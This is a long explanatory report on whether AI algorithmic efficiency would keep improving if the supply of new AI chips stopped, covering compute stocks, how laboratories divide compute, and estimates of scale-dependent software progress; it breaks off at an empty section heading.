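# Would AI algorithms keep getting more efficient if the supply of new AI chips stopped?

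## What would a chip freeze stop, and what could still improve?

Over the past decade, developers have made AI models more capable by training them with more computing power and by finding, through research, ways to get more out of each unit of it. Increasing computing power requires a steady supply of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). If the supply of new chips stopped for several years, computing power would soon stop growing. The effect on research is harder to predict, because researchers also need chips and because some of their past gains may have come from the growth in computing power itself.

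The usual example of a chip freeze is the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs, and it makes most of them in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a war or blockade could halt production there. Rivals would need years to build and tune replacement factories. Factories in other countries would still make some chips, so a complete halt is a simplification.

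An early report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gave three reasons to expect slower growth in computing power: the limited supply of AI chips, the cost of training, and the difficulty of coordinating very many processors. CSET judged that better algorithms and hardware would help but would probably not make up the whole difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity still grew roughly 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The leading AI companies have not yet gone through a chip freeze, so all the evidence on what they would do in one is indirect.

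### What the chips do now

Compute is the computing power used for AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. AI companies have three main uses for it.

Training compute goes into producing a particular model. Training begins with pre-training, a long first pass over general text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often at a small fraction of full size. Inference compute runs models after training, for customers or inside the laboratory.

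Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), and other research. The split is probably less lopsided when measured in FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and development and running models for customers (inference).

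AI systems now write much of the code for AI research, which has started to make research and inference hard to separate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore treat inference compute as a separate input to research. They quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They found almost no public data on how large that share is at any company.

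### How to measure better software

Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, from any cause other than hardware, including better training data. Many people call this "algorithmic progress", but Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks that is probably a bit of a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from data. The narrower term "algorithmic innovation" means one new method, such as a network architecture, an optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the model) or a training recipe.

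*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common measure for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain, based on how much extra training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. The gain is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs for equal performance.

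Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reduce a model's loss (its error in predicting text) to a certain value, and a new method needs 1 × 10²⁴. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. A company that adopts it can train as if its cluster were three times larger, without buying any chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from a series of innovations. Because gains overlap, the accumulated gain can be smaller than the product of the separate gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined a set of innovations whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7, and measured a joint gain of 7.9.

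*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the increase in training compute between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023) at about 10,000-fold. Software progress of 3× a year over those four years multiplies that by about 80, so effective compute rose roughly 800,000-fold. A chip freeze would eventually stop the growth in training compute, but it would not directly limit software progress.

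The 3×-a-year figure is quite uncertain. Ho's best guess including post-training is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and he says it might change from day to day.

### A freeze, a cap and a loss

A chip freeze is a halt of several years in the supply of new AI chips, while chips already installed keep running. The installed stock is all the AI chips in working order at a given moment. A freeze fixes the size of that stock, apart from breakdowns, but companies can still choose how to use it. A company could train a larger model than ever before by using chips that had been serving customers or running experiments, or by letting the training run last longer. If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, the company could in theory have done a run several times larger, but only by giving up the experiments that tell researchers how to design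 such a run.

A cap on the largest training run would have almost the opposite effect. A law or treaty might forbid runs above some number of FLOP while factories keep delivering chips, so compute for experiments and inference could keep growing. Something similar has already happened at OpenAI without a law. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is good evidence that a model can improve without a larger final run, but it is much weaker evidence about a chip freeze, because OpenAI's compute for experiments was still growing.

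Existing chips could also be lost through bombing, seizure or a long power failure. Total compute would fall at once, and companies would have to cut experiments, service to customers, or both. A war over Taiwan might cause some of these losses along with a freeze. But a freeze alone leaves researchers with the chips they have, so an argument that progress would collapse after a loss of chips does not apply to it.

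### Three questions about progress

To ask whether AI would "keep improving" during a freeze is to ask at least three things:

1. Would efficiency at today's scale go on improving, so that matching today's models took less and less compute?
2. Would the best models go on improving?
3. Would either keep its present pace?

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given capability without improving the most capable models. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of its parent model, BERT, and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency at about BERT's level of capability. But if the largest model in existence took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, he notes, distilling it does not give anyone a more capable model for the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Conversely, a company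 that moves chips from serving customers to one enormous training run may well get a better model without any software progress.

If a chip freeze held training compute flat, AI models would improve more slowly even if software progress continued at the same pace. Training compute has been growing by 4× to 5× a year. At 4×, combined with software progress of 3× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year, but under the freeze it would grow 3× a year. Capability scores have tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the best models would improve at a bit under half their former speed (log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44). Slower software progress would reduce that speed further. Over four years, software progress of 3× a year would multiply an unchanged cluster's effective compute by 81, while progress of 1.5× a year would multiply it by about 5.

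In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models would still improve "if computational power were frozen at current levels". They concluded that the models would, though the largest gains in their sample came from methods that need scale. They were interested in export controls, which deny chips to some countries while others go on buying. A country under such controls can borrow methods that researchers elsewhere developed with growing compute. In a worldwide freeze, no country would have growing compute with which to develop new methods for others to borrow.

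### Why progress might slow, and why it might not

Two arguments suggest that software progress itself would slow sharply. The first is that many past gains grew with the size of training runs. An innovation is scale-independent if its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every size, so that a gain of 3 in a small test is still 3 in a flagship run. It is scale-dependent if the gain changes with size, and in the cases that matter for a freeze, the gain mostly grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same distinction in terms of the capability added at a fixed training budget. Scale-independent progress adds the same amount at any budget, while scale-dependent progress may add much more at a large one.

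For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) of compute to match what the old method achieves with C. Suppose f(C) is 3 at one budget and 30 at a budget a thousand times larger. A company that enlarges its runs every year will then record steadily growing gains over the old method, all from one past innovation. If its budget stays fixed, the company keeps the gain it has, but that gain stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if most gains are of this kind, limits on compute, including those from semiconductor supply chains, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

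Cunningham and colleagues set out an extreme version. Let T stand for training compute and A for the quality of algorithms. In the conventional model, capability is A × T, so better algorithms can raise capability without limit even if T stays constant. In the extreme version, capability is min(A, T) × T, the smaller of A and T multiplied by T. If T is stuck at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 20 adds nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. They present this as a limiting case. They also offer a rival explanation for the historical pattern, which is that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because runs were getting larger. If so, the past is a weaker guide to a freeze, when researchers would have good reason to look for methods that suit the compute they have.

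The other argument is that researchers may run short of compute for experiments before they run short of ideas. An idea that works in a small test may fail in a large run, so researchers have to try ideas at several sizes. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to research can replace another. If it is zero and chips are the scarce input, doubling the number of researchers produces no more results. In the formula that economists use most often, there is a ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve only if the elasticity is below one.

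There are several replies to these arguments. The installed stock is equivalent to around 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by Epoch AI's count, so the compute available for experiments could still be large even if it stopped growing. Better data and post-training may depend less on the size of the training run. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the post-training improvements they surveyed raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and that fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Engineers have repeatedly made software faster without changing the hardware. AI systems might also take over much of the research and find efficient methods that people have missed, although they would have to share the installed chips with experiments and customer use.

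## How much computing power would researchers still have?

The figure of 20 million H100s counts chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, many of which were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take two. If the supply of new chips stopped, researchers would have some share of the running chips, plus chips still on their way to data centers, minus any that broke down.

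### A large and very young stock

These figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed is an imperfect measure of how fast a chip does real work, because the chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange data with other chips. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6×, but growth in "agentic inference capacity" (the capacity to run models that work through long tasks) at 4.6×. A freeze would therefore stop improvements in chip design that H100-equivalents don't fully measure.

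The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of the year. Older chips are a small part of the total. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the 20 million. Broadcom, which builds TPUs with Google, shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

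Since 2024, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. If buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total sold by the end of 2026 would be about 53 million. This extrapolation implies growth of about 2.7× over the year, close to the 2.6× in the November figure. If growth continued at that pace, starting the freeze a year later would leave researchers with a stock about two and a half times as large.

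### What factories outside Taiwan could still make

Epoch AI models the production of an AI chip in terms of three components, and a shortage of any one holds up the finished chip. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from South Korea. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the logic and the memory closely enough for data to move between them at full speed. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, is the industry standard, and most of its capacity is in Taiwan.

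Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. This makes TSMC's Arizona plants less of a safeguard than they seem. Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona in October 2025, but wafers from there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Without Taiwan, the Arizona plants would be useful for AI only to the extent that someone else could package their output.

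Samsung is better placed in one respect, because it makes advanced logic chips and HBM and does its own packaging, much of it in South Korea. Nvidia used Samsung for a generation of gaming chips in 2020, so a switch is possible. But a chip designed for TSMC's process would need extensive rework before Samsung could make it, and Samsung would then have to add capacity. Intel also has advanced factories and packaging plants outside Taiwan, though it has mostly used them for its own processors.

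Chinese makers would lose the least, since Huawei now relies on Chinese factories for its Ascend chips, but their output is small. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists 132,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in the last quarter of 2025, against 2.96 million from Nvidia. Huawei's share is about 3% of the total for the designers it covers. At that rate, Huawei would need a year to add 1% to a stock of 53 million. Huawei has been expanding, but its AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

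A deep cut in supply is therefore more realistic than a full freeze. Suppose, purely for illustration, that factories outside Taiwan could supply a tenth of 2026's output. That would be about 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year, or 6% of a stock of 53 million, which might be just enough to replace chips that break. With 30% of 2026's output, the stock would grow by almost a fifth in the first year, not counting breakdowns. That is far slower than its recent growth, but it would add many chips over several years.

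### Breakdowns, and chips on the way

Nobody knows very well how long AI chips last under heavy use. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figures are disputed, and that retirements make little difference while deliveries grow so fast. Retirements would matter more in a freeze, because no new chips would replace the lost ones.

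In one of the more detailed published records of failures, Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of 16,384 H100s training its Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced more than half of them to the GPUs or their memory. If each interruption had destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost about 17% of its chips a year. The true rate of permanent loss must have been well below that, since many interruptions came from software or network faults, and a restart or repair can bring a failed chip back into service.

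Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spread the cost of their servers over roughly five to six years in their 2025 accounts, which is longer than the failure record might suggest the servers last. These are accounting estimates, and they reflect obsolescence as well as wear. A data center operator may scrap a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity and floor space. During a freeze, operators would have no newer chips to install, so they would have good reason to run old ones until they failed.

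The age of the existing chips also helps. Epoch AI finds that older Nvidia generations tend to supply less than half of cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction, because newer chips add so much more, not because the older ones break. A fleet in which most chips are under two years old should get through a three-year freeze with most of them still within a six-year lifespan. Repairs would get harder, though, because manufacturers would run out of replacements, and the switches that connect AI chips also contain processors made by TSMC. Technicians would probably strip some broken servers for parts to keep others running.

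A reasonable working assumption is that 5% of the chips are lost each year, which would leave 86% of the stock after three years. A pessimistic assumption of 10% would leave 73%.

Chips already in the pipeline would help offset these losses. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet operating. Had deliveries stopped that day, the operating stock would still have grown by 25% to 67% as operators installed what they had bought. The lag between sale and operation may be shortening. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, described an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of the year. Wafers still inside Taiwan's factories might not add to this supply, since a war or blockade could trap them there unfinished. The pipeline would probably delay the effect of a freeze by only a few months.

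### How the laboratories divide their compute

Most of the world's AI chips are used outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of an operating stock of 16 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The remaining chips run recommender systems for advertising and social media, serve smaller AI companies and other cloud customers, or do scientific and other work.

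Final training runs take a small part of research compute at other developers as well as at OpenAI, where they took a tenth in 2024. Denain and Wu made the same calculation for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 12% of spending on research compute at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's split fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Cancelling final runs during a freeze would free little compute for experiments. At OpenAI's 2024 split, it would raise the rest of the research budget by only about 11%.

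Serving customers takes a much larger share of compute, about half at OpenAI in 2025 but less at Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the company's prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving paying customers, and at most $640 million went to free access to its Claude models. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. The share for paying customers had been as high as 44% a year earlier, so the research share rose even while revenue grew 14-fold.

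"Internal use" includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude, and some of that work is not research. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Still, they give a rough idea of how much more computing power could be moved to research.

### Moving chips from customers to research

If OpenAI had stopped serving customers in 2025 and used the freed compute for research, its research compute would have doubled. If Anthropic had done the same in the first half of 2026, its research compute would have risen by about half. These are the most the companies could have gained this way, and each could do it only once. When the world's stock of compute is growing 2.5× a year, a doubling equals about nine months of growth, and a 50% increase equals about five months.

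Moving compute from customers to research would be technically easy, but it would reduce revenue. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the same chips can generally run a model or test a new one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on compute for paying customers. On average, it would lose that much revenue, which pays for everything else, for each dollar of that compute it moved to research. Some customers bring in much less per dollar of compute, and a company would presumably drop those first.

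Computing power is already scarce, even without a freeze. Anthropic told investors that it had consistently had more customer demand than compute, and the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises work by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who find that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A freeze would raise prices further. That would make it more profitable to use each chip to serve customers, but it would also let a company earn the same revenue from fewer chips and give the rest to its researchers. More efficient software for serving customers could also free up chips. It is not obvious whether researchers would end up with more chips or fewer.

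A laboratory could also take over chips from other users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equaled a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Such deals could continue throughout a freeze, with research laboratories outbidding advertisers or smaller AI companies. Much would depend on whether the chips' owners were willing to rent them out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and most of them have other profitable uses for it. OpenAI has some protection against losing chips because it mostly rents them under contracts that last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

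Governments could either take computing power from researchers or protect their supply. If a war over Taiwan caused the freeze, armed forces and intelligence agencies would want more compute. The United States would have the most to requisition, since about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there. But the US government might instead treat AI research as part of the war effort and protect the laboratories' share. There is no numerical estimate for either possibility.

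### A three-year example

Research compute during a freeze is the stock multiplied by the survival rate and by the share that goes to research. The example below starts at the end of 2026 and uses these inputs:

- The stock is 53 million H100-equivalents, the extrapolation above. All of it is running by the end of the first year.
- An assumed 5% of chips fail for good each year.
- The leading laboratories' research takes 20% of the world's stock. This assumes that they still have 38% of it, as at the end of 2025, and that all of them divide it as OpenAI did.
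- In the cases with reallocation, the research share rises to 30% in the first year and stays there. This too is an assumption. It would match OpenAI moving half of its customer compute to research.

| Research compute (million H100-equivalents) | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze, research share stays at 20% | 10.6 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Full freeze, research share rises to 30% | 10.6 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
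| Deep cut to a tenth of 2026 output, share rises to 30% | 10.6 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 16.5 |
| No freeze, stock doubles each year, share 20% | 10.6 | 21 | 42 | 85 |
| No freeze, stock grows 2.5× a year, share 20% | 10.6 | 27 | 66 | 166 |

With reallocation, researchers would have more compute at the end of a three-year freeze than at its start, but only about a twelfth of what they would have had if the stock had kept growing at 2.5× a year. Nearly all of that gap comes from chips that were never made, and attrition adds little. Attrition of 10% a year would lower research compute at the end of the freeze from 13.6 million to 11.6 million.

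The least certain part of the comparison is how much computing power researchers would have without a freeze. Anthropic's orders suggest rapid growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, compared with the roughly $18 billion a year it was spending in early 2026. But laboratories have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that cannot continue for long. Epoch AI calculates that once it ends, growth of 4× a year at the leading laboratories would require the world's AI investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The table therefore includes a row in which the stock only doubles. In that case, the freeze with reallocation leaves researchers with about a sixth of the computing power they would otherwise have had.

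During the three years of the freeze, researchers could run well over twice as many experiments of a given size as in the three years before it, even though the number they could run each year would have stopped growing. Adding up the year-end figures gives 43 million H100-equivalent years of research compute for the three frozen years and about 16 million for 2024 to 2026, assuming a 20% research share in both periods.

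## How much of the past gain came from larger training runs?

A chip freeze would largely stop training runs from growing. To forecast software progress in a freeze, it would help to know how fast software improves when training runs stay the same size. The published rates don't measure this directly, because they come from years in which training compute grew 4× to 5× a year.

### Published rates of software progress

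*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a little under 3× a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about 6× a year, based on benchmark scores instead of loss. According to a survey by Epoch AI, Aaron Scher found a median of 16× a year in 2025, and his overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

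Unlike these estimates, Anson Ho's own best guess of 10× a year is meant to cover all of post-training. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

Researchers have fitted these rates in two main ways. One is to pick a narrow band of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Each band contains only a few models, so the results are erratic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used this method as a check and found rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year.

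The other way is to fit one formula to all the models. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation for how loss falls as models grow and train on more text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. To represent software progress, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar date. This treats a later model as if it had more parameters and more training data than it really did. They then chose the growth rates that best fit the recorded losses. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate for compute.

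The 6× estimate comes from a simpler formula, capability = k × log(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with log(F), and b is the quality of the software. Ho and his co-authors took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size. With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year. The rate is about 4× with k from Llama 2 alone, about 20× with k from Llama 3.1, and about 3× with k estimated from all models at once. The estimate of software progress is therefore very sensitive to errors in k.

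### Why the rates mix software with scale

In all these data sets, newer models tend to be larger. If the only two models on record were a small one from 2015 and a large one from 2023, we could not tell how much of the newer model's improvement in predicting text came from its size. Hundreds of models help, because laboratories with very different budgets publish in the same year, so models of different sizes can be compared within that year. But both formulas still assume that a year of software progress multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large runs.

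The data are a weak test of this assumption. Ho and colleagues also fitted versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, so that gains could depend on scale. Those versions matched the data almost as well as the one they chose. In the later benchmark study, Ho and his co-authors had too few models of different sizes to test whether gains depended on scale. The historical record is therefore compatible both with steady improvement at every scale and with improvement mostly in large runs.

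If the eight-month halving time held from 2014 to 2023, software progress over that period was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues warned against relying on this figure. They saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data and noted that older architectures can be more efficient than newer ones in small models. They found no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

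Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a separate problem. The formula treats every laboratory's software as equally good in a given year. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes gains from those methods to the data and underestimates software progress. If they use less data because their methods let them compete with less, the fit overestimates it.

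Some evidence points to the second kind of error. Experiments that hold the method fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, but the historical fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of software progress has β in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. This factor applies to the exponential growth rate, so if the whole estimate had this error, correcting it would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13× (the ninth root of 3).

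Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. He also simulated data in which true progress was 45% a year. When he gave data size and hidden software quality a correlation of 0.5, the fit returned 16.5% a year, and with a correlation of −0.5 it returned 93%. The simulation shows that moderate correlations can badly distort an estimate in either direction, though the exact numbers depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which nobody knows.

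Comparing models from different dates that used about the same training compute avoids some of these assumptions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models at fixed budgets of around 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP improved by a median of about 0.4 capability units a year, while the best models of any size improved by 0.55. Ho's survey for Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho estimates that this implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

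Models improved a lot at fixed training budgets, which suggests that progress could continue in a freeze. However, the estimates for individual budgets range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, and each is based on only four to ten models. The conditions were also closer to a cap on the size of training runs than to a freeze, because later developers had far more chips for experiments and may have used larger models to write or select their training data.

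### Repeating the history in small experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of model themselves. They write f(C) for an innovation's gain at compute C. If the gain changes with C, a rate measured in large runs may be a poor guide to the rate in small ones.

In their first experiments, called ablations, they replaced one component of a modern model with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The model was a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from a change to normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. The Adam family of optimizers gave 1.67× over simple gradient descent, and rotary embeddings, a newer way to represent word order, gave 1.44×. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies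 to its input, gave 1.17×. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the model adjusts during training, made less than a 5% difference.

These gains overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old components at once, efficiency fell by only 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× expected from measuring each component separately. The gap between 21.7× and 7.9× is the same effect across the whole change from a pre-Transformer model to a modern one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old components work badly among new ones, so putting one back alone makes it look worse than it was in its original setting.

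The measured gains are far too small to explain the 22,000× estimate. Estimates from the literature put further gains at 3× for better data, about 1.6× for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Dense models run all their parameters every time. Including these gains brings the total at this small scale to about 76×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

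### Two innovations that gained from scale

To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token after another, while a Transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. They then fitted a curve for each design to the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute.

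With the irreducible part subtracted, the LSTM's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.067 and the Transformer's in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in its training compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times at a loss of 4.4. Extended to 2017 training budgets, the curves imply a gain of about 77×.

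Most of the other innovations showed no such pattern. The Transformer with four old components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, and changing the optimizer made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the innovations they ablated are roughly scale-independent.

Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent gain in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate, and used this rule to train Chinchilla. Assuming DeepMind's scaling law is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at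 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The saving is hypothetical for many past models, because it is unclear which rule their developers followed.

The paper uses these results to reconstruct progress from 2012 to 2023. It assumes a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which follows the trend for notable models but is well below that year's largest runs. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352× gain, a better balance of model size and data for 3.7×, and the scale-independent innovations for about 2.6×. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

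At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same years could be only about 20×, or roughly 1.3× a year. The dates and inventions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the training run. A researcher who used a 10¹⁶ FLOP budget throughout would have seen software improve more slowly than hardware, which by the usual reading of Moore's law improved about 32× in ten years, or 1.4× a year.

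### Why the choice of baseline matters

Scale dependence also makes any single rate of software progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new ideas after the first model. Compared with LSTMs, the series gains about 63% a year in efficiency. Compared with dense Transformers, the same series gains nothing after the first model, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every size.

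The 63% comes from f(C), which rises as training runs get larger. If a company already uses Transformers, this rise does not let it get more from a fixed budget. Progress measured from an old baseline can look rapid for years even if developers find nothing better than their current methods.

A useful baseline for a freeze in chip supply is the best method available on the day it begins, used in the largest training run the installed chips allow. Measured against that, software progress consists only of new methods, better data and better use of existing methods. None of the published rates uses this baseline, though the fixed-budget comparison by Ho and his co-authors comes closest.

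### How reliable the reconstruction is

The reconstruction extrapolates from small experiments to a 2023 budget almost five orders of magnitude larger than the largest Transformer run. That Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. All the final experiments together took no more than three days on eight Nvidia V100s, an older type of GPU. Ho, writing for Epoch AI about an earlier version of the paper, called its extrapolation heroic and noted that scale dependence might itself vary with scale.

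Small errors in the slopes of the curves become large errors at much larger amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so that finding is more robust than the 3,360× estimate.

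The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper and reduce the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate for both designs, and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the single-layer one they used. They also cite a study of speech models in which Transformers had the steeper curve. Other studies in their survey found that architecture had little effect on the slope, though they did not all compare the same designs.

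The reconstruction stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it misses recent work such as reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It also includes no experiments on data, which Patel and Han (2026) found to be the main source of recent pre-training gains at a fixed training budget. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that capabilities kept improving in 2025 although training compute hardly grew. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent innovations do.

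### Other evidence on scale

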